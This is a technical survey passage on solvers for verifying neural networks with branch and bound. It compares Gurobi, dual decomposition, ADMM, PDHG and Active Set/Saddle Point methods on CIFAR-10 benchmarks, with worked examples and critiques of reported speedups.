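Lu and Kumar (2019) built the benchmark for *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*. It has three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, trained with Wong and Kolter's method to be easy to verify. "Base" has 3,172 ReLUs, "Wide" has 6,244, and "Deep" has 6,756 and more layers. Lu and Kumar kept the networks medium-sized because the time per LP rises substantially with size, and they wanted enough splits within the time limit to compare branching rules. Verifying a property means determining whether any perturbation of one image, within a given radius, can make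 one particular wrong class score higher than the correct one.

The table gives the average time per property in the 2020 experiments, with the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit in brackets. A timeout counts as 3,600 seconds.

| Method | Base (1,666 properties) | Wide (300) | Deep (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi, one CPU | 1,589 s (10.6%) | 2,912 s (50.7%) | 3,007 s (54.0%) |
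| BaBSR with the relaxation dual | 427 s (6.5%) | 1,049 s (20.0%) | 509 s (9.6%) |
| BaBSR with the supergradient solver | 377 s (5.8%) | 920 s (18.0%) | 390 s (7.2%) |
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 369 s (5.8%) | 891 s (18.0%) | 385 s (6.8%) |
| Gurobi's integer-programming solver | 2,036 s (36.4%) | 3,119 s (80.0%) | 2,997 s (73.6%) |

The proximal solver was 4.3 times as fast as Gurobi on Base, 3.3 times on Wide and 7.8 times on Deep. These factors understate the gap, because more than half of Gurobi's runs on the larger networks hit the time limit before finishing. However, Gurobi solved its LPs one after another on a single CPU, while the dual solvers bounded 200 or 300 nodes at a time on a GPU. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unfair but respond that parallelism is a large part of what their methods offer.

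Most of the improvement comes from replacing Gurobi with a first-order dual solver on a GPU. Switching to the relaxation dual of Dvijotham and colleagues cut the average time on Base by 1,162 seconds, and switching from that to the proximal solver cut it by another 58 seconds. The second switch still saves 14 to 24% of the running time, depending on the network.

### A smaller benchmark and a faster Gurobi

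De Palma and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 properties per network, a subset they named the OVAL dataset. They also ran Gurobi on six CPU cores, with different nodes on different cores.

| Bounds at each node of BaBSR | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, six cores | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| Relaxation dual | 813 s (20%) | 639 s (13%) | 257 s (4%) |
| Supergradient solver | 776 s (19%) | 562 s (12%) | 229 s (3%) |
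| Proximal solver | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |
| Better of CROWN and Wong and Kolter | 2,418 s (66%) | 3,043 s (84%) | 2,055 s (53%) |

The proximal solver's advantage over Gurobi shrinks to a factor of 1.7 on Base, 2.5 on Wide and 3.8 on Deep, partly because of the extra cores. The properties also differ. The proximal solver's timeout rate fell by about half on Wide and Deep but rose from 5.8% to 20% on Base, so the smaller set of properties is probably harder there. Averages from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

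On Base, the proximal solver is barely faster than the relaxation dual and slower than the supergradient solver. It takes about a fifth less time than the relaxation dual, but only on the larger networks.

Lu and Kumar chose the perturbation radii by binary search so that each property would be moderately difficult for BaBSR with Gurobi. This makes the benchmark more informative by removing trivial and hopeless cases. It also excludes properties that BaBSR solves immediately but that are hard for other verifiers, which probably puts the Gurobi baseline at a slight disadvantage.

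### Time per node, and what timeouts do to it

On Base in 2021, BaBSR processed an average of 7,014 nodes per property with Gurobi and 166,478 with the proximal solver. Dividing time by nodes gives about 0.19 seconds per node for Gurobi and 4.9 milliseconds for the proximal solver. The proximal solver is 40 times as fast per node but only 1.7 times as fast overall, because it processes 24 times as many nodes. Looser bounds are a plausible explanation for the extra nodes.

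Timeouts account for most of the nodes, however. Twenty of the proximal solver's 100 properties ran for the full hour, and those 20 hours make up 89% of its running time. A run that times out adds as many nodes as the solver can process in an hour, so a faster solver gets a higher count on the properties it fails to solve. The factor of 24 mostly reflects speed and is weak evidence of how many nodes a proof needs.

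The 2020 paper allows a cleaner estimate. It groups the Base properties by how long Gurobi took, and its node counts exclude timeouts. Gurobi solved every property in the "easy" group (under 800 seconds) and the "medium" group (up to 2,400 seconds), while the proximal solver timed out on two properties in each group.

| Base properties, 2020 | Gurobi: time | Gurobi: nodes | Proximal: time | Proximal: nodes |
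|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (467) | 546 s | 580 | 74 s | 1,378 |
| Medium (773) | 1,370 s | 1,409 | 130 s | 3,270 |

Here the looser bounds require about 2.3 times as many nodes, but each node takes 0.04 to 0.05 seconds instead of 0.95. Timeouts affect even these rows slightly, since the two in the easy group account for about 15 of the 74 seconds. The averages for all Base properties include timeouts in the time but not in the nodes, so dividing time by nodes overstates the time per node. The overstatement is larger for the proximal solver because timeouts make up more than half of its average time on Base, but only about a quarter of Gurobi's.

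Gurobi's time per node fell by a factor of five between the papers, roughly the speedup six cores should give. The proximal solver's time per node fell by a factor of about eight, for less clear reasons, though fuller batches and a faster implementation could both contribute.

### One-pass bounds in the same tree

The last row of the 2021 table gives results for BaBSR with bound propagation for the output bound. It processed 726,000 nodes per property on Base, more than four times as many as with the proximal solver, but still timed out on 66% of the properties. It timed out on 84% of the properties on Wide and 53% on Deep.

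Each node takes 3.3 milliseconds with one-pass bounds and 4.9 with 100 proximal iterations. Both versions recompute intermediate bounds after every split, and that work, along with the rest of the search, apparently takes most of the time. Dropping the iterations therefore saves only about a third of the time per node and makes the bounds much looser.

Another explanation from De Palma and colleagues is that one-pass bounds can't pass dual information from parent to child, while an iterative solver builds on what it found earlier. This is plausible, but their experiments don't separate this effect from the fact that one-pass bounds are looser to begin with. The ablations vary the bounding algorithm, the branching rule and the intermediate bounds, but none starts the proximal solver from CROWN's multipliers at every node, which would isolate the effect of the warm start.

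### What each part of BaDNB contributes

The ablations do show the effect of the other design choices. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the cells give the average time and number of nodes per property on the OVAL dataset.

| Configuration | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 809 s, 166,478 | 499 s, 80,704 | 207 s, 18,140 |
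| Filtered smart branching | 527 s, 94,959 | 246 s, 21,429 | 31 s, 1,704 |
| CROWN in place of interval arithmetic for intermediate bounds | 385 s, 56,824 | 248 s, 15,750 | 18 s, 490 |
| Intermediate bounds only at the root | 329 s, 97,219 | 230 s, 43,953 | 11.4 s, 534 |
| Adaptive number of iterations (BaDNB) | 309 s, 38,497 | 166 s, 11,259 | 10.5 s, 368 |

Better branching has the largest effect, especially on Deep, where it cuts the time by a factor of more than six. Computing intermediate bounds only at the root nearly triples the number of nodes on Wide but cuts the time by 7%, because a node takes 5 milliseconds instead of 16.

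The adaptive rule helps most on Wide, where De Palma and colleagues' tables show average time falling from 230 to 166 seconds, a further reduction of 28%. They report it as 40%, which seems to come from dividing by the new time instead of the old one. On Base and Deep the reduction is 6 to 8%.

### Against other verifiers

On two benchmarks, De Palma and colleagues also compared BaDNB with complete verifiers from other groups. The second benchmark uses two larger networks trained with COLT and 100 CIFAR-10 test images, excluding misclassified ones. Each property covers all nine wrong classes at once. One network has 16,643 ReLUs and 82 properties, with brightness perturbations of 2/255. The other has 49,411 ReLUs and 56 properties, with perturbations of 8/255.

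| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | COLT, 2 steps | COLT, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) | 211 s (5%) | 667 s (14%) |
| BaBSR, proximal | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) | 842 s (22%) | 1,249 s (34%) |
| BaBSR, Gurobi | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) | 1,314 s (26%) | 1,461 s (36%) |
| Gurobi's integer solver | 2,582 s (57%) | 1,703 s (38%) | 1,831 s (25%) | 1,353 s (26%) | 1,611 s (38%) |
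| ERAN | 806 s (5%) | 632 s (9%) | 546 s (0%) | 1,137 s (28%) | 1,542 s (41%) |
| nnenum | – | – | – | 1,081 s (29%) | 1,431 s (39%) |
| VeriNet | – | – | – | 846 s (23%) | 1,225 s (34%) |

ERAN combines abstract interpretation with LP and integer-programming solvers. nnenum enumerates activation patterns, and VeriNet is another branch-and-bound verifier. Their figures come from VNN-COMP 2020, a competition for verification tools, where each tool ran on its own CPU hardware.

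The abstract of the 2021 paper describes BaDNB as "cutting average verification times by factors up to 50". This figure most likely comes from the comparison with ERAN on the Deep network, where ERAN averaged 546 seconds and BaDNB 10.5, a factor of 52. The same comparison gives factors of 2.6 on Base and 3.8 on Wide, so the 50 describes only Deep, where both verifiers solved every property. On Base, ERAN was slower on average but left five properties unsolved, compared with seven for BaDNB.

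The COLT comparison with the competition tools is weaker evidence than it looks because those tools had five minutes per property while BaDNB had an hour, and the table counts every timeout as a full hour. VeriNet failed on 19 of the 82 properties of the smaller network. If it had needed slightly more than five minutes for each, its average would have been about 81 seconds, well below BaDNB's 211. That best case is unlikely, but with an hour per property VeriNet's average could have been anywhere from 81 to 846 seconds.

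BaBSR with Gurobi had the same one-hour limit as BaDNB, so that comparison is sounder. On the smaller COLT network, BaBSR left 21 of 82 properties unsolved and BaDNB left four. On the larger one, BaBSR left 20 of 56 unsolved and BaDNB left eight. On the smaller network, BaBSR processed only 32 nodes per property on average, at about 40 seconds per node, while BaDNB took about 0.1 seconds per node. Verifiers built on optimised bound propagation have since competed on these benchmarks too.

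## 2020 to 2026: other first-order solvers for the same linear program

The decomposition solvers improve multipliers to approach the optimum of the triangle relaxation from below. Other groups have applied different first-order methods to the same LP. Given the same intermediate bounds, every method that converges reaches the same value, so the methods differ mainly in speed and in whether they give a valid bound when stopped early.

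### A forward pass that is always feasible

Two of the researchers behind the earlier duals, Bunel and Dvijotham, also worked on a solver that moves through feasible points of the LP. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, start from the fact that the LP confines each ReLU output to an interval. Once x̂ is known, x must lie between max(x̂, 0) and the upper edge of the triangle, u(x̂ − l)/(u − l). Any such x is a mixture of the two ends:

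x = (1 − θ)·max(x̂, 0) + θ·u(x̂ − l)/(u − l), with θ between 0 and 1.

If the solver treats θ as the variable, one forward pass turns an input x_0 and a vector of θs into a point that satisfies every constraint of the LP. The only remaining constraints are 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1 and x_0 ∈ C. A projected gradient method can handle these by computing the gradient with backpropagation, taking a step and clipping each variable to its range. If every θ is fixed at 0, each ReLU is exact and the method becomes an ordinary gradient-based adversarial attack.

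The construction works only if the interval for x is never empty. That is guaranteed if l and u are valid bounds for the relaxed network as well as the real one, which is true when they come from interval arithmetic or from LPs over the earlier layers.

The new problem has the same minimum as the LP but is no longer convex, because the θs of different layers multiply one another. Its objective value is also an upper limit on the LP's optimum, so it proves nothing. To get a lower bound, the solver uses the gradient with respect to each ReLU output as a multiplier. A positive gradient puts a price on the lower limit of that output and a negative one on the upper limit. The resulting Lagrangian is convex, so its linear approximation at the current point never exceeds it, and the minimum of this approximation over a box is a valid bound. The solver stops when the relative gap between the objective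 and the bound is under 1%. (The paper's definition of the gap has one difference the wrong way round, but the derivation after it is correct.)

### One step to the optimum in the example

In the two-ReLU network, the outputs are

p = (1 − θ_1)·max(2x + 2y, 0) + θ_1(x + y + 2),

q = (1 − θ_2)·max(3x + y, 0) + θ_2((3x + y)/2 + 2),

and the solver minimises p − q. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues start every variable in the middle of its range, which here means x = y = 0 and both θs at ½. The objective is 0. If we take the slope of the ReLU at zero to be 0, the gradient is (−¼, ¼) for the inputs and (2, −2) for the θs. Any step size of at least 4 then leads to x = 1, y = −1 and θ = (0, 1), where the objective is −3, the LP's optimum. Their line search begins at a step size of 100, so the first step is enough.

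The lower bound stays below −3. With multipliers of 1 and −1 on p and q, the Lagrangian is max(2x + 2y, 0) − (3x + y)/2 − 2. Its minimum over the square is −3, at (x, y) = (1, −1), where the ReLU has a kink. A linear approximation there with a ReLU slope of 0 or 1 has a minimum of −4, the same as CROWN's bound, and only slopes from ¼ to ¾ give −3. The convergence theorems assume smooth functions, and Bunel, Hinder and colleagues leave the nonsmooth case to future work.

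The example also has a false minimum at (−1, −1), where both triangles shrink to a point and both outputs are 0 whatever the θs are. If θ = (1, ½), no small move lowers the objective, so the solver stays at 0 instead of reaching −3. Since the θs don't affect the outputs at this point, the solver can reset them to (0, 1), and the gradient then leads away from the corner. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version of this reset always reaches the global minimum. The number of gradient computations it needs to reach a gap of ε grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε for the simple method when it stays away from such corners. The constants can grow exponentially with depth.

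In tests on one network with 46,912 hidden units and SoftPlus activations (a smooth version of the ReLU), the activations stayed away from the corners when the network had been trained on adversarial examples, but came close to them when it had been trained with interval bounds.

### What the speed test measured

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues compared their solver with the relaxation dual of Dvijotham and colleagues on CIFAR-10. These are the averages for ReLU networks trained on adversarial examples:

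| Hidden units | Relaxation dual | Nonconvex reformulation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,308 | 711 ms, 500 iterations | 177 ms, 9 iterations |
| 46,912 | about 1,100 ms, 284 iterations | 175 ms, 5 iterations |

General-purpose convex solvers were far slower. On a network with 100 hidden units, ECOS took 13 seconds per bound and SCS, a first-order solver, took 170 seconds. Neither was feasible on the larger networks.

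The new solver needed more than 50 times fewer iterations, but the running time fell only by factors of 4 and 6. Dividing time by iterations gives about 20 and 35 milliseconds per iteration for the reformulation, against 1.4 and 4 for the dual, although the paper describes the time per iteration as roughly equal. The line search is a likely reason for the slower iterations, because each trial step needs another forward pass. A search that starts with a step size of 100 and multiplies it by 0.8 after each failed trial takes about 20 trials to reach 1.

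The baseline, the relaxation dual, may also have been weaker than necessary because its step size shrank so quickly. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues started the step size at 10⁻² and cut it by a factor of ten every 100 steps. With Adam, a multiplier can therefore move by about 1 in the first 100 steps but only about 0.11 in the remaining 400. On most of the networks the baseline often reached its limit of 500 iterations, which they attribute to the kinks in its objective. De Palma and colleagues got better results on the same dual by decreasing the step size linearly. However, the baseline could stop as soon as it matched the new solver's bound, which worked in its favour.

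The test included neither Gurobi nor the decomposition solvers. Its intermediate bounds came from interval arithmetic, which makes the LP very loose. On the largest ReLU network, the average bound on the violation of the property fell from 2.4 million to 1.5 million, but a proof requires a value below zero. The solver got near the LP's optimum quickly in this experiment, but the LPs were too loose to be useful.

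The reformulation is also difficult to use in branch and bound. In a node that fixes a ReLU as inactive, the forward pass can still produce a positive x̂ because the reformulation has no constraint to prevent it. A verifier could drop the condition x̂ ≤ 0 and keep only x = 0, which is sound but loses the improvement that the decomposition dual gets from its multipliers on split neurons.

### DeepSplit and its copies

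In *DeepSplit*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2021) aimed to solve the relaxation accurately instead of settling for a weaker one. They used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an operator splitting method. Such methods divide a problem into parts that are each easy to solve, then make the solutions agree. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* is an unrelated method for choosing which neuron to split.

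Projecting onto a piece of the decomposition dual requires solving a quadratic program, so DeepSplit makes the pieces smaller by treating each linear layer and each activation layer as a separate operation. Let v_0, v_1, …, v_m be the values that pass between operations, with v_0 the input and v_m the output. Operation j has its own copy a_j of its input and e_j of its output, and the pair (a_j, e_j) must lie in a set S_j. For a linear layer, S_j is the graph of the layer. For an activation layer, S_j is a collection of triangles, one per ambiguous neuron. The copies must satisfy a_j = v_j and e_j = v_{j+1}.

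With a penalty weight κ and scaled multipliers ν_j and ω_j for the two equations, one iteration has three steps.

1. Update the shared values. The new v_0 is the point of C nearest to a_0 − ν_0. Each v_j in between is the average of a_j − ν_j and e_{j−1} − ω_{j−1}. The output is v_m = e_{m−1} − ω_{m−1} − 1/κ.
2. Replace each pair (a_j, e_j) with the point of S_j nearest to (v_j + ν_j, v_{j+1} + ω_j).
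3. Add v_j − a_j to ν_j and v_{j+1} − e_j to ω_j.

All of these have formulas. For an activation layer, the second step finds the nearest point of a triangle in the plane, separately for each neuron. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the nearest point to (g, h) is

a = (I + WᵀW)⁻¹(g + Wᵀ(h − b)),  e = Wa + b.

The matrix I + WᵀW stays the same throughout the run and from one node to the next, so the solver can factorise it once and reuse the result.

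For a convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, which has 65,536 inputs, a dense inverse would take up 17 gigabytes. DeepSplit avoids this by using the fast Fourier transform. If a convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, the transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, here 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, and the solver inverts each separately. Ordinary convolutions do not wrap around, but padding the image with zeros, applying a wrap-around convolution and cropping the result gives the same output, and padding and cropping are also linear operations.

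### Why an early stop needs one more step

ADMM stops when two residuals are small. One is the disagreement between the shared values and the copies, and the other is proportional to how far the copies moved in the last iteration. Until then the iterates violate the LP's constraints, so the current output v_m can be above or below the optimum.

In the two-ReLU example, if every copy and multiplier starts at zero and κ = 1, the first iteration gives v_m = −1. The network can reach −2, so −1 is not a lower bound on its output. With κ = 0.1, the same iteration gives −10.

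The multipliers give a valid bound however early the solver stops. The bound is the decomposition dual q(ρ), with ρ_k for each hidden layer set to −κ times the multiplier ν on the activation layer's input copy. After the first iteration of the example, these multipliers are still zero because the output's multiplier has affected only the last linear layer, and the bound is −4.

The extra variables that make ADMM's projections easy also take up memory. Each hidden neuron has two values, x̂ and x, and for each one the solver stores the shared value, two copies and two multipliers. That makes ten numbers per neuron, compared with three or four for the proximal solver. High accuracy may not be the right goal when verification has a fixed time limit. The bound only has to be on the right side of zero, so ADMM's extra precision helps only when the margin is small. Chen and colleagues applied the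 method to image classifiers, reinforcement learning and the reachable states of systems controlled by neural networks. For reachable states, the size of the bound matters as well as its sign.

### Multipliers proposed by a graph network

Any multipliers give a valid bound, so a verifier can take them from any source, including another neural network. In *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021) trained two graph neural networks, which process data arranged as nodes and edges. One chooses the ReLU to split and the other computes lower bounds. Jaeckle explains in *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks* that the second network produces a dual solution of the convex relaxation.

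The approach replaces a rule for updating the multipliers with a learned one. A trained network can exploit regularities across the thousands of similar problems that branch and bound generates. Poor updates from the network can loosen the bounds but not invalidate them.

Unlike the other solvers, the learned rule has to be trained, which is worth the time only if a user has many properties to verify on similar networks. Supergradient steps with suitable sizes converge to the LP's optimum, but the graph network may stop improving well short of it on a network that differs from those in its training set.

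### General LP software on the GPU

The comparisons with Gurobi in 2020 and 2021 used its CPU algorithms, which factorise large matrices. The usual alternative is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, or PDHG. To minimise cᵀv subject to Av = b and limits on each entry of v, it keeps a vector ζ of multipliers and repeats two updates with step sizes h and h′:

v_new = v − h(c + Aᵀζ), clipped to the limits,

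ζ_new = ζ + h′(A(2v_new − v) − b).

To handle inequality constraints, the method only needs to clip their multipliers as well. Each iteration multiplies once by A and once by its transpose, which GPUs do quickly. PDLP, an LP solver that Google researchers published in 2021, adds constraint rescaling, adaptive step sizes and restarts from averaged iterates to this method. GPU versions followed, and commercial solvers including Gurobi have added similar first-order options.

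Bunel, Hinder and colleagues tried PDHG on verification LPs in 2020, using an internal implementation. It did not converge within 100,000 iterations on their test problems, and they left it out of their results. Hinder later helped develop PDLP, and the test predates that solver's published improvements, so it is weak evidence about current software. The test also measured convergence, and a solver may produce useful multipliers without converging.

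Their paper includes a small LP that explains part of the difficulty:

minimise −x_n subject to 0 ≤ x_1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x_i ≤ x_{i−1} for i = 2, …, n.

The optimum has every x_i equal to 1. Starting from zero, PDHG needs at least n − 1 iterations before x_1 moves at all, because the objective involves only x_n and each iteration passes information across one constraint. The nonconvex reformulation solves it in one step. Setting every x_i to 0 corresponds to θ_i = 1, and the gradient then reaches x_1 directly. (The paper gives θ = 0 for this starting point, where the gradient is zero if n is 3 or more.)

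In a network LP, information crosses one layer at a time, and few of the networks in these benchmarks have more than ten layers. This chain effect can explain a handful of lost iterations, but not 100,000. A more plausible cause is weights of very different sizes, which make LPs hard for any first-order method. Rescaling and restarts are meant to help with this.

### The solvers side by side

The table lists how many numbers a solver stores per hidden neuron for one bound, excluding temporary space. The PDHG row is for an ambiguous ReLU with separate variables for x̂ and x.

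| Method | Numbers per hidden neuron | Work per iteration | Valid bound if stopped early | Warm start from the parent node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's dual simplex | Depends on the factorisation | Linear systems for the whole LP | Yes | Yes, from the parent's final corner |
| Supergradient solver | 4 | One backward and one forward pass | Yes | Yes |
| Proximal solver | 3 or 4 | Two of each, with two inner passes | Yes, after evaluating q | Yes |
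| Nonconvex reformulation | 1 (θ), plus momentum | One of each, plus line-search passes | Only from its paired dual value | Possible, but split conditions are lost |
| DeepSplit | 10 | One projection per operation | Only after a dual evaluation | Yes, and the factorised matrices carry over |
| Graph network | 1 multiplier, plus its internal state | One run of the graph network | Yes, after a dual evaluation | Possible, with the parent's multipliers as input |
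| PDHG | 5 | One product with A and one with Aᵀ | Only after a dual evaluation | Yes |

The dual bound is simple to evaluate in PDHG because every variable in a network LP has finite limits. For any ζ whose entries for the inequality constraints have the right signs, the bound is −bᵀζ plus the minimum of (c + Aᵀζ)ᵀv over all v within those limits.

### One large LP or thousands of small ones

PDLP was built for a single LP too large to factorise, whereas branch and bound produces thousands of moderate-sized LPs that differ only in l and u. A standard LP interface would store each node's constraints separately. For 200 nodes of one of the 4,804-ReLU networks of Tjeng and colleagues, the first convolution alone would require almost ten million coefficients. A solver could share one copy of the matrix across the batch, or apply the filters directly as the decomposition solvers do, but that would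 effectively make it a specialised verifier.

With the proximal solver, BaBSR took about 5 milliseconds per node on the Base network, including the time to compute intermediate bounds. An LP solver that took one second per batch would have to process 200 nodes in each batch to match that time per node. Nodes in a batch also converge at different speeds, so a solver that runs until the last one meets its tolerance wastes work on the others, some of which the verifier could already have discarded.

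*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses PDHG in a way that fits this workload, though it solves general nonlinear optimisation problems, not verification LPs. It bounds many boxes of inputs at once on a GPU. On each box, bound propagation gives linear lower bounds on the objective and every constraint, which form a small LP. To bound this LP without solving it exactly, the solver adds the constraints to the objective with nonnegative multipliers, minimises over the box using the signs of the coefficients, and improves the multipliers with a fixed number of Adam steps. Because Adam can stop far from the LP's optimum, the solver also computes multipliers with batched PDHG and keeps whichever give the best bound.

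Minimising x over [0, 1] subject to x ≥ ½ shows how a multiplier on a constraint can tighten a bound. The box alone gives a bound of 0, and if the box is split, any piece that contains 0 still gives a bound of 0. With a multiplier of 1 on the constraint, the objective becomes x + (½ − x), which is ½ everywhere, so the bound is ½.

Within 180 seconds per problem, GEAR solved 421 of 505 benchmark problems, including 38 that Gurobi did not, while Gurobi solved 401, including 18 that GEAR did not. GEAR accepts looser bounds per box than a full LP would give and compensates by processing more boxes. Zhou and colleagues say this helps more on highly nonlinear problems of low or moderate dimension than on large structured ones. The totals combine the effects of bounding, branching and the search for feasible points, so they do not show how much PDHG alone contributes.

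## 2021 to 2026: the same methods on tighter relaxations

Solvers for the triangle relaxation can't give a tighter bound than its optimum. In the two-ReLU example, that optimum is −3, while the true minimum is −2. A decomposition's best bound is the optimum over the intersection of its pieces' convex hulls, so tighter bounds need pieces that describe more of the network. If each piece covers only one activation layer over a box of inputs, the best bound is the same as the triangle relaxation's. Later solvers either include the linear layer before the ReLU in the relaxation or account for dependencies between neurons in the same layer.

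### A ReLU and the weighted sum before it

The triangle relaxation bounds a ReLU's output using only its input x̂, not the values in the previous layer that produced x̂. In the example, the LP's solution is x = 1, y = −1. The second ReLU's input 3x + y is then 2, but the LP sets its output to 3. The triangle allows this because the point (2, 3) is a weighted average of its corners (−4, 0) and (4, 4). Those corners occur at the network inputs x = y = −1 and x = y = 1, and no weighted average of these two inputs is (1, −1).

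Anderson and colleagues removed this slack in a relaxation they published in 2020. It is the convex hull of the ReLU together with the weighted sum before it. Let the neuron have inputs v_1, …, v_m, weights w_j and bias b. Let L_j and U_j be the limits of v_j at which w_j v_j is smallest and largest, and let a be the variable between 0 and 1 from the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, where 1 means active. For every set S of inputs, the neuron's output x satisfies

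x ≤ Σ_{j in S} w_j(v_j − L_j(1 − a)) + Σ_{j not in S} w_j U_j a + ba.

If a = 1, x is the weighted sum, and the right-hand side is the same sum with every term outside S replaced by its largest value. If a = 0, x is 0, and the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms w_j(v_j − L_j).

For the second ReLU and S = {y}, the inequality is q ≤ y + 1 + 2a, where q is the ReLU's output. The triangle relaxation already contains q ≤ 3x + y + 4(1 − a). Adding this to twice the first inequality removes a, and dividing by 3 gives q ≤ x + y + 2. The objective is then at least max(2x + 2y, 0) − (x + y) − 2 = |x + y| − 2 ≥ −2, so the one extra inequality makes the bound exact.

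A neuron with m inputs has 2^m of these inequalities, and a neuron in the last hidden layer of the Base network has 1,024 inputs. But finding the most violated inequality takes only one comparison per input. For given values of v and a, input j contributes w_j(v_j − L_j(1 − a)) if it is in S and w_j U_j a if it is not, so it goes in S when the first number is smaller. At the LP's solution, a is ¾. The input x contributes 3.75 inside S and 2.25 outside, and y contributes −0.75 inside and 0.75 outside. The most violated inequality therefore has S = {y}. It limits q to 1.5, while q is 3 in the LP's solution.

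Anderson and colleagues used this in a cutting-plane method, which solves the LP, adds the most violated inequalities and solves the LP again. The method made integer-programming solvers much faster on small networks, but it still relies on a general-purpose solver.

### Multipliers on the inequalities

De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, built two GPU solvers for the relaxation of Anderson and colleagues. The decomposition dual was unsuitable because, if a piece contains a linear layer followed by its ReLUs, each step of the solver requires solving an LP with exponentially many constraints. The relaxation dual was also unsuitable because the minimisation no longer splits by layer when the multipliers are on the combined equation x_k = relu(W_k x_{k−1} + b_k).

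De Palma and colleagues put a nonnegative multiplier on every inequality and kept only the interval bounds on individual variables as constraints. The inner minimisation then sets each x and each a to one end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Their printed formula for the network input x_0 has the wrong sign, and an implementation that copied it would return invalid bounds.

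They also kept the intermediate bounds l and u as separate constraints. The constraints for the empty set and the full set have the same form as the triangle relaxation's two upper limits, x ≤ ua and x ≤ x̂ − l(1 − a), but use interval arithmetic bounds in place of l and u. Without the tighter l and u, the new relaxation can be looser than the triangle. On a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, it gave a lower bound of −1.286, against −1.227 for the triangle.

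If the solver leaves out all the other sets, it has three multipliers per hidden neuron: ψ on x ≥ x̂, φ_0 on x ≤ ua and φ_1 on x ≤ x̂ − l(1 − a). This is the Big-M solver, named after the large constants in such formulations. It starts with all multipliers at zero, which gives the interval arithmetic bound, and improves them with Adam, resetting any negative multiplier to zero. The best bound it can reach is the optimum of the triangle relaxation.

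In the example, write p for the output of the first ReLU and φ_S for the multiplier on the set {y}. The dual function is the minimum, over x and y in [−1, 1], p and q in [0, 4] and a in [0, 1], of

p − q + ψ(2x + 2y − p) + φ_0(q − 4a) + φ_1(q − 3x − y − 4(1 − a)) + φ_S(q − y − 1 − 2a).

The upper limits on p are missing because they don't affect the bound.

| ψ | φ_0 | φ_1 | φ_S | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
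| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | −3 |
| ½ | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | −2 |

The second row is the best the Big-M solver can do. In the third row, every coefficient except p's is zero, and the constant terms sum to −2.

### Active Set

The first of the two solvers, Active Set, works with a few of the exponentially many multipliers and treats the others as zero.

1. Run 500 iterations of the Big-M solver.
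2. At the current minimiser, find the most violated set S for each neuron, and add its multiplier with a starting value of zero.
3. Continue the Adam steps on all multipliers, including the new ones.
4. Return to step 2 every 450 iterations. Each round adds two sets per neuron, up to a total of seven.

Each multiplier's supergradient entry is the amount by which its inequality is violated, so step 2 adds the multipliers along which the dual rises fastest. At the Big-M optimum of the example, a minimiser has x = 1, y = −1 and q = 4. The inequality for {y} is violated by 2 if a = 1 and by 4 if a = 0, and the solver adds it in both cases. The choice of sets matters a lot. When De Palma and colleagues added random sets instead, the bounds were only marginally better than those of the triangle relaxation.

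Each iteration takes more computation as the number of sets grows, because each set needs its own pass through the network with some of the weights left out. In a convolutional layer, the missing weights change as the filter moves over the image. Ordinary library functions can't handle this, so the solver cuts the image into the patches that the filter covers and multiplies each patch by its own version of the filter. This takes 16 to 64 times less memory and arithmetic than writing the convolution as a full matrix.

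Memory use also grows. A set is a yes-or-no choice for each of a neuron's inputs. The last hidden layer of the Wide network has 100 neurons with 2,048 inputs each, and one round adds two sets per neuron for one node. Stored in full, those sets have 409,600 entries, though they add only 200 multipliers.

### Saddle Point

The second solver, Saddle Point, can use all the inequalities without storing their multipliers. The dual function depends on a layer's multipliers only through four vectors of sums: their total for each neuron, a total passed back to the previous layer through the masked weights, and two totals weighted by the limits L and U. By keeping these sums up to date, the solver can evaluate the dual with one backward pass.

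Updating the sums would normally mean adding exponentially many terms. Saddle Point avoids this with Frank–Wolfe steps, which move towards a corner of the feasible set. The multipliers are unbounded, so the solver first caps their total for each neuron. At a corner of the capped set, at most one of a neuron's upper-limit multipliers is nonzero, and it belongs to the most violated inequality. Each step therefore adds one term to each sum, which the solver finds with the one-comparison rule.

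The algorithm updates the network variables and the multipliers together, both with a step size of 1/(t + 10) at iteration t. Any cap on a neuron's multipliers gives a valid bound, but a cap that is too small can exclude the best multipliers and lower the best possible bound. A binary search could find a safe cap but might require running the solver to convergence several times. De Palma and colleagues instead set each cap to the neuron's multiplier total after the Big-M or Active Set initialisation, or to a small constant if that total was zero.

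### Bounds compared with Gurobi

De Palma and colleagues compared the solvers on CIFAR-10 images, using a normally trained Wide network and perturbations of 5/255. Gurobi solved either the triangle relaxation alone or the triangle relaxation with one added inequality per neuron. The second option takes two LPs. Gurobi ran on four CPU cores, and the dual solvers ran on one GPU.

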